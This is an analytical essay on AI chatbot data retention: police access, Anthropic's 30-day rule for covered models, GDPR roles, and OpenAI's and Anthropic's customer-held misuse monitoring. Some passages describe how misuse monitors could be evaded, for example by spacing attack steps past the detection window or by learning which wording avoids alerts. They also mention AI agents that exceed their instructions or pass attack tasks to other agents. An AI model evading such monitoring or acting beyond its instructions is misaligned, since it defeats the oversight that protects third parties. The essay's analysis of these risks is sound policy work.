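The total rose about elevenfold in 18 months. Crime involving ChatGPT did not necessarily grow at the same rate, because more people used the chatbot over that time and more detectives probably thought of asking for data. The figures also exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only in broad ranges (0 to 249 for the second half of 2025).

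In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of ten emergency requests. Those 84 accounts are a very small share of the service's hundreds of millions of users. The copyright order affected far more people than all of these warrants combined, so users who worry only about the police are overlooking the larger exposure.

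Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It also accepts civil subpoenas and promises to notify users before disclosure "where legally possible and appropriate" (OpenAI, 2026). The company can reject a defective request and warn the user under these policies, but it cannot refuse a valid warrant because it had promised to keep chats private.

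A government agency can delay deletion without a warrant. Anthropic explains that under US law an agency may ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency obtains the legal process needed to see them. Suppose a user deletes a chat on 1 March and the developer keeps a safety copy for 30 days. If the police send a preservation request on 20 March, the copy is kept until 18 June, which gives them plenty of time to get a warrant. If the developer kept safety copies for only seven days, the copy would already have been deleted when the request arrived.

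For some crimes that would be a real loss, and a developer may reasonably decide to keep logs longer for its own investigations. But when it weighs a log's effect on users, it should consider what courts and police can do with the data as well as what its own staff intend to do. In the EU, it cannot count the log's usefulness to the police as a reason for keeping it, because the Court of Justice does not normally accept that as a company's legitimate interest.

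Article 48 of the GDPR gives European users some protection against foreign demands. It recognises a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, though there may be other grounds for a transfer. In the New York case, OpenAI still froze Europeans' deleted chats for several months before the parties agreed to lift the freeze on them.

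### What people stop asking

The best-known evidence that surveillance changes what people look up comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly views of 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and al-Qaeda, before and after the leaks. Views had climbed to about 3.0 million a month just before June 2013. They fell by roughly a quarter, to about 2.2 million, within two months and had not recovered more than a year later.

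In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They had people rate search terms for sensitivity, then tracked searches for those terms in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. After the leaks, searches fell for terms that the raters thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

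Neither study was a controlled experiment. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks, which would make the later drop on Wikipedia look larger. The data also don't show whether the people who stopped reading or searching were students giving up on essays or people with worse intentions. Both studies concern reading and searching under secret government surveillance, whereas a chatbot user writes to a company that has told her it checks for misuse. Knowing about the checks may make her less afraid, but she may also be more careful because she reveals much more in a conversation than in a search.

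The users a developer would most want to keep talking may be the most easily deterred by fear of police involvement. For example, a man frightened by his violent thoughts about his family could ask a chatbot where to get help. If he believes the question might lead to a police visit, he may not ask anyone. The Canadian bill's duty to direct such users to support would do little for someone who has already stopped writing to the chatbot.

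But a shooting cannot be undone. Most people would expect a teacher or neighbour who read a credible plan to kill children to call the police, and it is hard to see why a company's employees should keep quiet because they read it in a chat log. A person planning a murder has no good claim to confidentiality about the plan. When the danger is serious and a trained reviewer finds it credible, this argument should outweigh the user's privacy and any opt-out, even if the user has named no date or victim.

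It justifies disclosing one person's relevant chats after someone has read them, but not storing everyone's chats in case one of them turns out to matter. Storing everyone's chats is closer to the surveillance that Penney, Marthews and Tucker studied. A narrow referral rule will probably frighten fewer people, but only if they can tell that it is narrow. OpenAI's transparency page reports the number of requests it receives from governments and the number of child-abuse reports it files. It gives no figure for the users OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative for threats of violence, so users have no way of knowing how often this happens.

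## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for zero-retention customers

The New York preservation order did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering businesses zero data retention on its most capable models. Customers who had it could keep it for older models, but to use the new ones they had to let Anthropic store their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

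Less than three months later, Anthropic began exempting some of these customers. It had a serious safety argument for the rule, but published little evidence that it needed to store every customer's prompts for 30 days.

### What changed on 9 June 2026

On that day Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 was for approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* designates both as covered models, meaning models whose capabilities "create elevated risk if misused". The company later added their successors to the list.

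Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the help page that announced the rule, limits it to three groups of zero-retention customers:

- businesses that reach Claude directly through Anthropic's programming interface;
- businesses that use Claude Code, its programming tool, under an Enterprise plan;
- businesses that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

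Nothing changed for consumers or for businesses on ordinary terms, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule was a condition for using its new models. The analyst firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), described the rule as overriding existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out, which is right for prompts sent to those models. Anthropic did not start storing what customers sent to older models, and a customer could turn on retention in one workspace and keep zero retention in the rest. A customer that disliked the rule could stay on the older Claude Opus 4.8 and do without the new models' abilities.

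Zero retention had exceptions even on the older models. Anthropic describes these agreements as a promise not to store inputs or outputs "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its Usage Policy. If Anthropic had relied on the misuse exception to store everything for 30 days, the promise would have meant almost nothing. Asking customers to turn on storage was fairer because they at least knew what they were accepting.

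Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June because of a US government export-control directive. The retention rule still applied when it restored Fable 5 on 1 July, as *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned.

### Who may read the logs, and what outlives 30 days

In its June help page, Anthropic promised that only a small group of approved reviewers could read stored conversations, using tools that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading anything. It also said that a tamper-proof log would record each access, and that it would delete the data automatically after 30 days, with two exceptions.

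By late July, Anthropic had renamed the page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and reworded the most important conditions:

| Question | June wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|
| When may staff read a conversation? | If it is flagged for "potential serious harm", or if the customer asks in writing | Through a "controlled access path", for example after an automated flag for "potential harm" |
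| What may Anthropic keep after 30 days? | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |
| Can reviewers copy or export data? | No, their tools prevent it | Not mentioned |

The wording of both exceptions became broader. The June page gave two grounds for reading a conversation, and the flag had to concern serious harm. The July page gives one ground as an example, so there may be others, and drops the word "serious".

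The change to the deletion rule matters more because a classifier can flag a conversation without anyone looking at it, whereas somebody normally has to decide to open an investigation. Classifiers flag many innocent conversations, so the July wording allows Anthropic to keep such prompts from a hospital or law firm beyond 30 days. Anthropic's general schedule for business accounts allows it to keep flagged chats for up to two years, and the same limit presumably applies here.

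Anthropic may not have changed its practice. Both versions say longer storage is rare, and the July text may simply describe the existing practice more accurately. But Anthropic's documents are still inconsistent. In November, *Covered Models* still limited the exception to safety investigations and called 30 days a minimum, while the help page says that data is deleted after 30 days. A customer that cares about the difference should have the narrower wording written into its contract.

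Anthropic also published a technical white paper on the system's design. According to Forrester, it covers how the data is used, what safeguards apply and when Anthropic keeps data for longer. By October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* no longer referred customers to the white paper.

Eligible customers can check some of these promises themselves. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that notifies a customer within two business days when an employee has viewed the customer's content. Each entry gives the employee's department, but not their name, and one of four reason codes. The codes cover reading content for a safety review or an incident that affects the customer, and keeping it longer for a policy investigation or a child-safety report. A signed log, still in beta, lets the customer detect later changes to the entries.

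Customers have to apply for the feed, and it does not cover Claude used through Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or the version that Google manages. It also does not record automated scanning, so an empty feed means only that no employee has looked.

Some customers also encrypt their stored data with a key they control. If Anthropic preserves a conversation for an investigation, it re-encrypts it with a key the customer doesn't control, so the customer can't end the investigation by withdrawing its own key. This makes sense if the customer's own staff are under suspicion, but the customer loses control of the content it would probably most want to control.

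### Harm that one request does not reveal

Anthropic's main argument is that some misuse cannot be detected from a single exchange. A request may look like ordinary work until someone compares it with the same person's earlier requests or with requests from other accounts. A system that checks each prompt and immediately discards it cannot make that comparison. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, says that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time".

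OpenAI agrees with Anthropic on this point. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, as saying that risks in more capable models often emerge over several interactions. This is stronger evidence than a similar statement from Anthropic, because OpenAI was promoting a zero-retention product at the time and had a commercial reason to say that no interaction history was needed. The two companies disagreed about who should hold that history.

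Anthropic also argues that retention protects the customers themselves. Thieves steal business customers' credentials and use the model in their name, which can happen even to a well-run bank that trusts all its employees. The customer may eventually notice the theft from the bill, but abnormal use is hard to detect without a record of normal use.

A customer can accept the risk that zero retention poses to its own systems, but not the risk to anyone else's. Only the developer and the customer are parties to a zero-retention agreement. If a thief or a dishonest employee uses the customer's account to attack a hospital, the patients suffer, though they never agreed to give up any protection.

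This is the best reason to limit zero retention, and it fits the legitimate-interest test well, since the hospital is a third party with an interest in not being attacked. The argument is stronger for more capable models, because each missed attack could do more damage, and this gives Anthropic a principled reason for not applying the rule to its older models.

But zero retention also protects many third parties, such as the patients described in a hospital's prompts and the clients and opponents described in a law firm's. These people did not agree to 30 days' storage, just as the victims of an attack did not agree to go without monitoring. A hospital can't waive its patients' confidentiality just because it wants a better model.

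The harms also differ in size and likelihood. Almost every stored prompt is innocent, and most people described in them will suffer nothing worse than the storage itself. A serious attack is rare but can close a hospital for weeks. This comparison supports some monitoring, but it does not show whether Anthropic has to keep the text itself or why it needs 30 days rather than ten.

### What Anthropic has detected

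Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and attempts to misuse Claude for biology or weapons. One espionage operation, which Anthropic linked to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic stresses that it chose notable cases, so they do not show what misuse usually looks like.

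Retention helps investigators find third parties who were attacked, as well as the attackers. In one case, criminals stole an organisation's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. If an investigator had discovered this on the last day and had only a week of prompts, she would have seen about a third of the campaign. She might never have learned whom the criminals attacked in the first two weeks, and so could not have warned them.

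The case does not show that a blanket rule was necessary. To judge that, we would need to know whether the stolen key belonged to a zero-retention customer, how the investigators first noticed it, and whether freezing the account's data at that moment would have been enough.

The threat report creates a more awkward problem for the rule. All but one of the misuse cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another model. Anthropic had therefore found almost all the misuse on models that the rule did not cover and for which it still offered zero retention.

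The threat report describes no series of attacks on covered models that the stored prompts helped to stop, and there are good explanations for this. By the end of August, Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two months, and Mythos 5 was open only to approved partners. Anthropic also says its safeguards greatly reduce what the models will do for an attacker, and the storage rule itself may have deterred some people. A company is entitled to take precautions before the first disaster, but without such a record of attacks stopped, Anthropic has to defend the rule as a precaution.

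Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is better evidence, and direct evidence, that a history of requests can be necessary. According to the summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has seen attackers use customers' compromised accounts and keys against those customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

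This argument still leaves much of the necessity test open. "Several" doesn't give a detection rate, and the attacks could have unfolded over two days or over 25. The blog, which is otherwise quite critical of the company, describes this as a standard argument for keeping security records, and that seems right. But security teams usually keep records of their own employer's systems, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep the contents of its customers' work.

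Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks its monitoring catches or misses, or how many of its flags are wrong. It could report how many confirmed cases depended on prompts more than a week old without revealing how it found those cases.

### Why customers objected

Many businesses had chosen zero retention because they owed confidentiality to someone else. In its September announcement, Anthropic listed privileged legal material, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports among the data that only certain people may see. A bank's own compliance staff have the training and clearance to read such material, but an Anthropic reviewer may have no right to read it, even if they are trustworthy.

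US health law raises a similar difficulty. A hospital normally needs a business associate agreement, a contract about protecting patient data, with each vendor that handles patient data on its behalf. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from different companies, and before Anthropic's retention rule those companies had never seen Bedrock customers' prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Bedrock user who had a business associate agreement with Amazon and asked how to get one with Anthropic.

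Because Anthropic had become a holder of their data, even companies that had no objection in principle had to update contracts and tell their own customers about the new vendor. Forrester pointed out that an ordinary software supplier could switch on a covered model overnight, so a business might have its data stored under the rule without deciding to use Claude.

Stored prompts can also be stolen or sought in lawsuits. The customers who had insisted on zero retention were probably those with the most sensitive data, and the rule meant that Anthropic kept it for 30 days. Access controls reduce the risk that an employee will misuse the data, but they don't protect it as well as deletion would. The New York case had already shown that a judge can order a developer to keep data well past a scheduled 30-day deletion.

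Chris Farris, a security researcher quoted by InfoQ, worried that the US CLOUD Act would let American authorities obtain European companies' data. The law can require US providers to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. European customers had been protected mainly because nobody kept the prompts. Moving the log from Anthropic to Amazon, Google or Microsoft would not remove this risk, because they are US companies too.

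Forrester noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing models with the government, and described safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as now adjacent. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order concerned government access to models before release, not access to customers' prompts.

Anthropic had itself foreseen the objection about competition. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, it warned that the rule would be unpopular and could harm the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". It nevertheless considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Days later, OpenAI previewed a system that would keep zero retention for its business customers. If careful customers moved to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose their business without making anyone safer, and attackers could move just as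 easily.

### From the launch to September

On launch day, Anthropic's help page carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, as shown in a copy shared by a Hacker News user (lebovic, in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*). A copy from the next day omitted them. Stripe's security chief had praised Anthropic's openness about data handling. In September, the company also welcomed the chance to keep the logs in its own cloud account.

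Within a day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Microsoft told employees to use its own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. The company also offered Fable 5 to its business customers as a preview model, switched off by default.

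Some of the anger was about how the rule was introduced. InfoQ reported that Amazon's retention setting went live in the same minute as the models, without advance notice to security teams. Amazon let companies block data sharing across their whole organisation, but mentioned this only in a subsection of its documentation. A German user wrote on the Reddit forum that the rule would be "a deal breaker", and guessed that many European companies would feel the same.

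Anthropic and Amazon also gave customers conflicting information. Anthropic told Bedrock users on its June help page that stored data would stay in their Amazon environment. Amazon warned them in its launch announcement that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explained that the required setting allowed AWS to share data with the model's provider. A company that relied on Anthropic's page could have sent confidential prompts to Anthropic without realising it.

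By August, Anthropic was working with more than 100 customers on a different design, although The Stack expected the 30-day period to remain. On 1 September, the company acknowledged that many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found it hard to use models that required data retention. It announced a system of customer-controlled storage and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until that system was ready.

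*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the retreat to pressure from businesses. Customers who did not qualify still had to accept 30-day retention, so "Drops" is too strong. Some businesses also remained concerned. In mid-September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported, citing The Information, that some large companies were limiting which models their staff could use. They feared that developers would train on their intellectual property, although Anthropic had promised at launch not to train new Claude models on the stored data. In November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

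The temporary exemption weakens the claim that 30 days' storage was essential for every customer. If Anthropic could go several months without storing the eligible customers' prompts, it presumably did not think the danger from those accounts was extreme. Anthropic could answer that it chose these customers and limited the exemption to their own internal business applications. It also kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption after misuse. These conditions are sensible, but they suggest Anthropic could have distinguished between customers from the start.

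### Anthropic as processor or controller

European law requires it to be clear who is responsible for the stored prompts, but the companies' documents describe the roles differently. InfoQ called Anthropic a sub-processor, meaning a company that handles data for another processor. Microsoft tells its customers that the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how retained data are stored and processed. Anthropic promises to report security breaches in line with its data processing addendum, the contract that normally governs a processor's work, but a controller could make the same promise, so it does not show that Anthropic is a processor.

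Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, the answer depends on whether Anthropic itself decided why and how the stored prompts would be used, not on these labels.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that it remained a processor. The customer turned retention on, and one purpose of the retention was to protect the customer from stolen credentials. Cloud companies often provide standard security features that customers can accept or refuse but not redesign, and doing so does not by itself make them controllers. AWS's *Data retention* is written to support this reading, stating that by choosing the relevant setting "you are explicitly instructing us to retain your inputs and outputs".

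This argument is strongest for stolen keys and weak when Anthropic checks whether the customer's own employees are breaking Anthropic's Usage Policy. Anthropic decided that this monitoring was necessary, set the 30 days, and chose who may read the prompts and which ones it may keep for longer. The customer decided only whether to use the model. Because the customer must give the instruction and cannot change its terms, the instruction looks more like consent to Anthropic's plan.

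The treatment of encryption keys also supports this conclusion. Anthropic may preserve a conversation outside the customer's key so that the customer cannot interfere, and at least at that point it is very probably a controller. For the ordinary 30-day log, Anthropic may be a joint controller with the customer under Article 26, since both want to detect stolen credentials and the customer switched on the storage.

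Amazon has since changed its arrangement and now stores the prompts for up to 30 days, carries out any human review itself and does not share the content with Anthropic. This removes much of the confidentiality problem but may not remove Anthropic's legal responsibility. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that joint controllers do not all need access to the data. Anthropic still requires the review for use of its model, so a regulator could find that Anthropic helps determine the purpose of the processing.

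If Anthropic is a controller, it needs its own legal basis, almost certainly legitimate interests. Preventing serious attacks on third parties is a strong interest. It is harder to show that Anthropic needs the full text for 30 days, and that it can satisfy Article 9 when the prompts contain health data. A healthcare customer's agreement to the storage is evidence of what the customer expected, but little evidence of what its patients expected.

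The customer must also justify giving data to another controller, because this is a disclosure, whereas giving data to a processor is part of the customer's own processing. A hospital that collected records to treat patients, for example, would have to explain why it may pass them to a software company looking for misuse. Professional secrecy rules may forbid this even if the GDPR does not.

Suppose a doctor in Turin uses Fable 5, with storage at Anthropic, to shorten a patient's discharge letter, and on day five the patient asks for the letter to be deleted from the log. If Anthropic is only a processor, the hospital can instruct it to delete the letter, and Anthropic must normally comply. If Anthropic refuses because it needs the full 30 days for its own monitoring, it is no longer acting on the hospital's instructions, and the patient may object to Anthropic directly. Anthropic would then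 need compelling grounds to keep a letter that no system had flagged. It would also have to find the letter, although it may know the hospital's account but not the patient's name.

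## Monitoring without the developer holding the logs

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a system to detect misuse spread over several requests while the prompts and answers stay in storage controlled by the business customer. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. At the time, Anthropic still required zero-retention customers to accept 30 days of storage when they used its best models. Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September and opened a public beta in November.

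Both systems still store conversations and use software to read them. The main change is that the customer's own staff investigate suspicious conversations. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's credentials, but badly if the customer is breaking the rules.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's older safeguards for zero-retention customers check each request separately. In The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives reporters an example of what these safeguards miss. A user asks about a flaw in a firm's software, then later, in a separate chat, asks how remote access works and which security products would detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may show that the user is preparing an attack.

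To make that comparison, the system has to keep the earlier conversation somewhere. A Florida consultancy explains the procedure, based on OpenAI's implementation guide, in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*:

1. A classifier refers a request for further checks, or a sampling rule selects one.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage, where they expire after 30 days.
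3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy of the text.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives a safety signal with the category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

The customer may not set its storage to delete the records early. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot open a record with its key alone. In OpenAI's general system for such keys, OpenAI creates a key for the data and the customer controls a master key. The encryption keeps OpenAI's employees from reading the conversations, but OpenAI's monitoring software must be able to decrypt them to search for misuse.

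OpenAI began the rollout on 22 September. It had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its developer documentation now cites an appendix to that paper.

The same documentation qualifies the August promise to keep offering zero retention. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers on particular models, after telling them in writing, and to use one of two other arrangements instead. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff may not read them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is only for investigating or preventing "severe risk activity", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

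### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system appears to keep a fuller record. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account. Automated systems analyse what Anthropic calls "a rolling window of traffic" for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

When the safeguards find something, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the customer's security team can collect the alert from the company's storage or feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The team can then look up the conversations in its own storage. On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data stay in its environment.

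Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one. A company that moves its logs to its own account should therefore check that it has also turned on automated review, because the move alone may not keep Anthropic's reviewers out.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic did not give the length of the rolling window when it announced the system. The length matters because an attacker who knew the window was seven days could wait eight days between steps. The Stack reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". If that lets them choose any period, a customer could weaken the monitoring by deleting its logs quickly.

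| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage; OpenAI's servers under Private Retention | The customer's Amazon or Google storage in the beta |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer, if it turns on its own keys |
| What the customer stores for monitoring | Requests that a classifier referred or a sampling rule selected | Prompts and answers generally |
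| For how long | 30 days | No length given at the announcement |
| What the developer's staff learn | Category and severity | No prompts or answers; Anthropic did not describe any signal to its own staff |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer can do without the content | Act against the account on the strength of the signal | Block single requests; Anthropic did not describe further steps |

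Neither company cited an independent test when it announced its system. Anthropic published many endorsements from customers, who mostly praised their control over the data. None said how many attacks the system catches.

### One alert in each system

Suppose a logistics firm in Rotterdam hires Noor, a security tester, to try to break into its warehouse system. On Monday she asks the model to explain a weakness in the firm's file-transfer software. On Wednesday she asks for a small remote-access program, and on Friday she asks which security products would detect it. The firm has authorised all of this, but a thief using her login could send the same requests.

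Under OpenAI's system, a classifier refers the requests from Wednesday and Friday, and the sampling rule happens to select Monday's. The system connects the three requests and raises an alert. The firm gets the details, while OpenAI learns only that one of its customers has a serious cybersecurity alert. The firm's security manager finds Noor's contract and closes the case in ten minutes.

OpenAI doesn't know about the contract, and if Noor's work sets off more alerts, it has to decide what to do about the account based on the alerts' category and severity. Under its safety checks for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The new alerts may follow a different timetable.

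The firm can appeal by sending OpenAI evidence. It can easily share Noor's contract, but the conversations describe an unrepaired vulnerability in the warehouse system. If OpenAI insists on seeing them, the firm must choose between losing access to the model and revealing the vulnerability. A hospital or law firm would have a harder choice, because the conversations that would clear it might contain a patient's or client's secrets.

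Under Anthropic's system, the firm stores all three conversations whether or not a classifier flagged any of them. The software connects them and creates a Safety Case, which the same manager closes for the same reason. If a thief had sent the requests, the manager would cancel the login. Anthropic has left these decisions to the customer, but its announcement does not explain when it would suspend the whole firm or how the firm could appeal. A customer that depends on Claude should have the grounds for suspension and the appeal process written into its contract.

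If the firm drops Noor because of a mistaken alert, she may need her own appeal. The developers' announcements either cover only customers' appeals or don't cover appeals at all, so she would have to take it up with the firm. She can use the GDPR to ask the firm for her data, as the blocked Vinted users did.

### How "zero" the retention is

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Gogia also thinks zero retention has only moved the work of investigation to the customer. Convective likewise says storage has moved to the customer, in "a bucket you own".

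"Zero" therefore describes what the developer keeps, and only approximately. OpenAI keeps its index and any image flagged as possible child-abuse material. Its servers may also hold encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours so that the model can process similar prompts faster. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies once the data have reached the customer's storage, so they presumably hold the data briefly before that. These exceptions are small compared with a 30-day log of everything. OpenAI's Private Retention is a larger departure because OpenAI itself stores the content, and the company sensibly gives it a different name.

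A customer that holds the log also takes on the legal risk that comes with it. The New York preservation order did not cover zero-retention chats, but a bank that uses either system may have weeks of its employees' AI conversations in its own storage. If someone sues the bank, the other side's lawyers can ask for them. Many large companies already keep records of this kind, but some chose zero retention to avoid creating more.

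The customer must also answer requests from people whose data is in the log. Suppose a hospital uses OpenAI's system, and a patient is legally entitled to have a letter erased that a doctor pasted into a prompt. OpenAI's rule against setting the storage to delete records early does not release the hospital from the GDPR, because Article 17(3) has no exception for a supplier's technical requirements. The hospital needs a way to find and delete a single record, and it should test this before it receives any requests.

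### When the customer is the suspect

The customer is probably the best reviewer when someone steals its credentials or when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. The customer wants the attack to stop and knows things the developer does not. A reviewer at Anthropic who read Noor's three conversations would suspect a burglar, because the reviewer would not have the contract that explains them, which is on file in Rotterdam.

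But Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing both send alerts to the customer by design. Suppose the owner of a small software company uses the company's account to build a tool for hacking into hospitals. He would receive the alerts about his own conversations and could ignore them. He could also compare the conversations that caused alerts with those that did not, and learn which wording avoids detection. A bank, by contrast, must hide a suspicion report from the customer it concerns.

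An insider in the right job has almost the same advantage. The security manager who receives the alerts could close any about himself, and an administrator might delete the stored conversations. OpenAI's index offers some protection because it should show that a record is missing. A company can add to this by sending every alert to a second department, such as internal audit, but this would cover dishonest companies only if the developer required it.

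Even an honest customer may prefer not to report misuse. If a bank discovers that an employee used its AI account to attack a supplier, its lawyers may advise it to dismiss the employee and tell nobody. With a central log, Anthropic's investigators can look for the victims and warn them. If only the bank can read the log, the supplier's protection depends on whether the bank admits what happened.

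Attackers who use several customers' accounts are harder to investigate without a central log. Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An investigator with a central log could search every account for the same piece of code, but if ten customers each hold part of the evidence under their own keys, nobody can read all of it. The monitoring software might still find the connection, but neither announcement makes clear whether the software compares different customers' conversations.

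OpenAI can still use the category and severity of an alert to decide whether to warn the customer, ask for an explanation, restrict access to one model or close the account. It doesn't have to prove a crime before it stops serving a company that keeps producing serious alerts and refuses to explain them. But it may also cut off honest security firms, whose daily work resembles an attack, if they can't reveal their clients' secrets in an appeal.

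A signal is much less useful for anything beyond acting on the account. OpenAI could hardly write a helpful police report if all it had were the labels "cyber" and "high". Anthropic also promises not to train its classifiers on these customers' conversations, which protects the customers but means that the classifiers will not be trained directly on new attack methods that appear there.

Safety Retention is OpenAI's best way to deal with an account that already gives cause for concern, because it lets people read the account's flagged content. It resembles the targeted retention that the EU's top court allows states to order. Its weakness is the written notice, which gives an abuser time to leave before OpenAI stores anything. Leaving would at least end the abuse on OpenAI's model, but the abuser could continue with another company's.

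### Customers who are left out

Neither system covers consumers. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI's system excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic built its system for businesses. Customer-held logs would make little sense for consumers, because an alert about a person planning a poisoning would go only to that person.

These arrangements are harder for smaller firms to use. OpenAI must approve a customer for zero retention, and the customer must then have its own cloud storage and meet other technical requirements. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* asks companies to fill in a form but warns that this "does not guarantee" access. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and reading the data.

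Staff to review alerts may cost more than storage. Help Net Security told security managers at regulated firms that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". A large bank has people to do this overnight, but a medical practice with four employees does not. If the practice uses OpenAI's programming interface on ordinary terms, OpenAI keeps its prompts in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and sometimes longer. Its patients then have less protection than a big hospital's, although their information is just as sensitive.

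The customers who helped Anthropic design its system included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security described these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. They could advise well on what a bank needs, but they had no reason to ask for a version that a small business, such as a dental practice, could operate.

### Two million planted secrets

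Many companies buy access to AI models through intermediaries, and a promise not to keep data may not cover every company that handles the prompt. In November 2026, HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, published a study of what happens to secrets that pass through these intermediaries. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes the experiment and its results.

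For months, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a different secret, such as a link that looked like it worked or a key to an Amazon cloud account, so if someone later used a secret, the researchers could tell which route between customer and model had leaked it. They traced about 2,000 routes and found at least three AI providers that attackers had breached. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. Attackers used a couple of hundred stolen keys to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services, in some cases within hours.

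Much of the risk came from the length of the chain, because every company along it can read the whole prompt. A router is a service that forwards a prompt to one of several models, and it may offer the job to a marketplace that gives it to the cheapest seller. One router sent prompts to a marketplace without disclosing it, and several hundred routes passed through a system that nobody could identify.

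One AI lab retrieved planted links from about two-thirds of the prompts that the researchers had marked for zero retention. McDaniel also reports that automated scrapers came back for planted links two or three days after a request, so someone must have stored those links.

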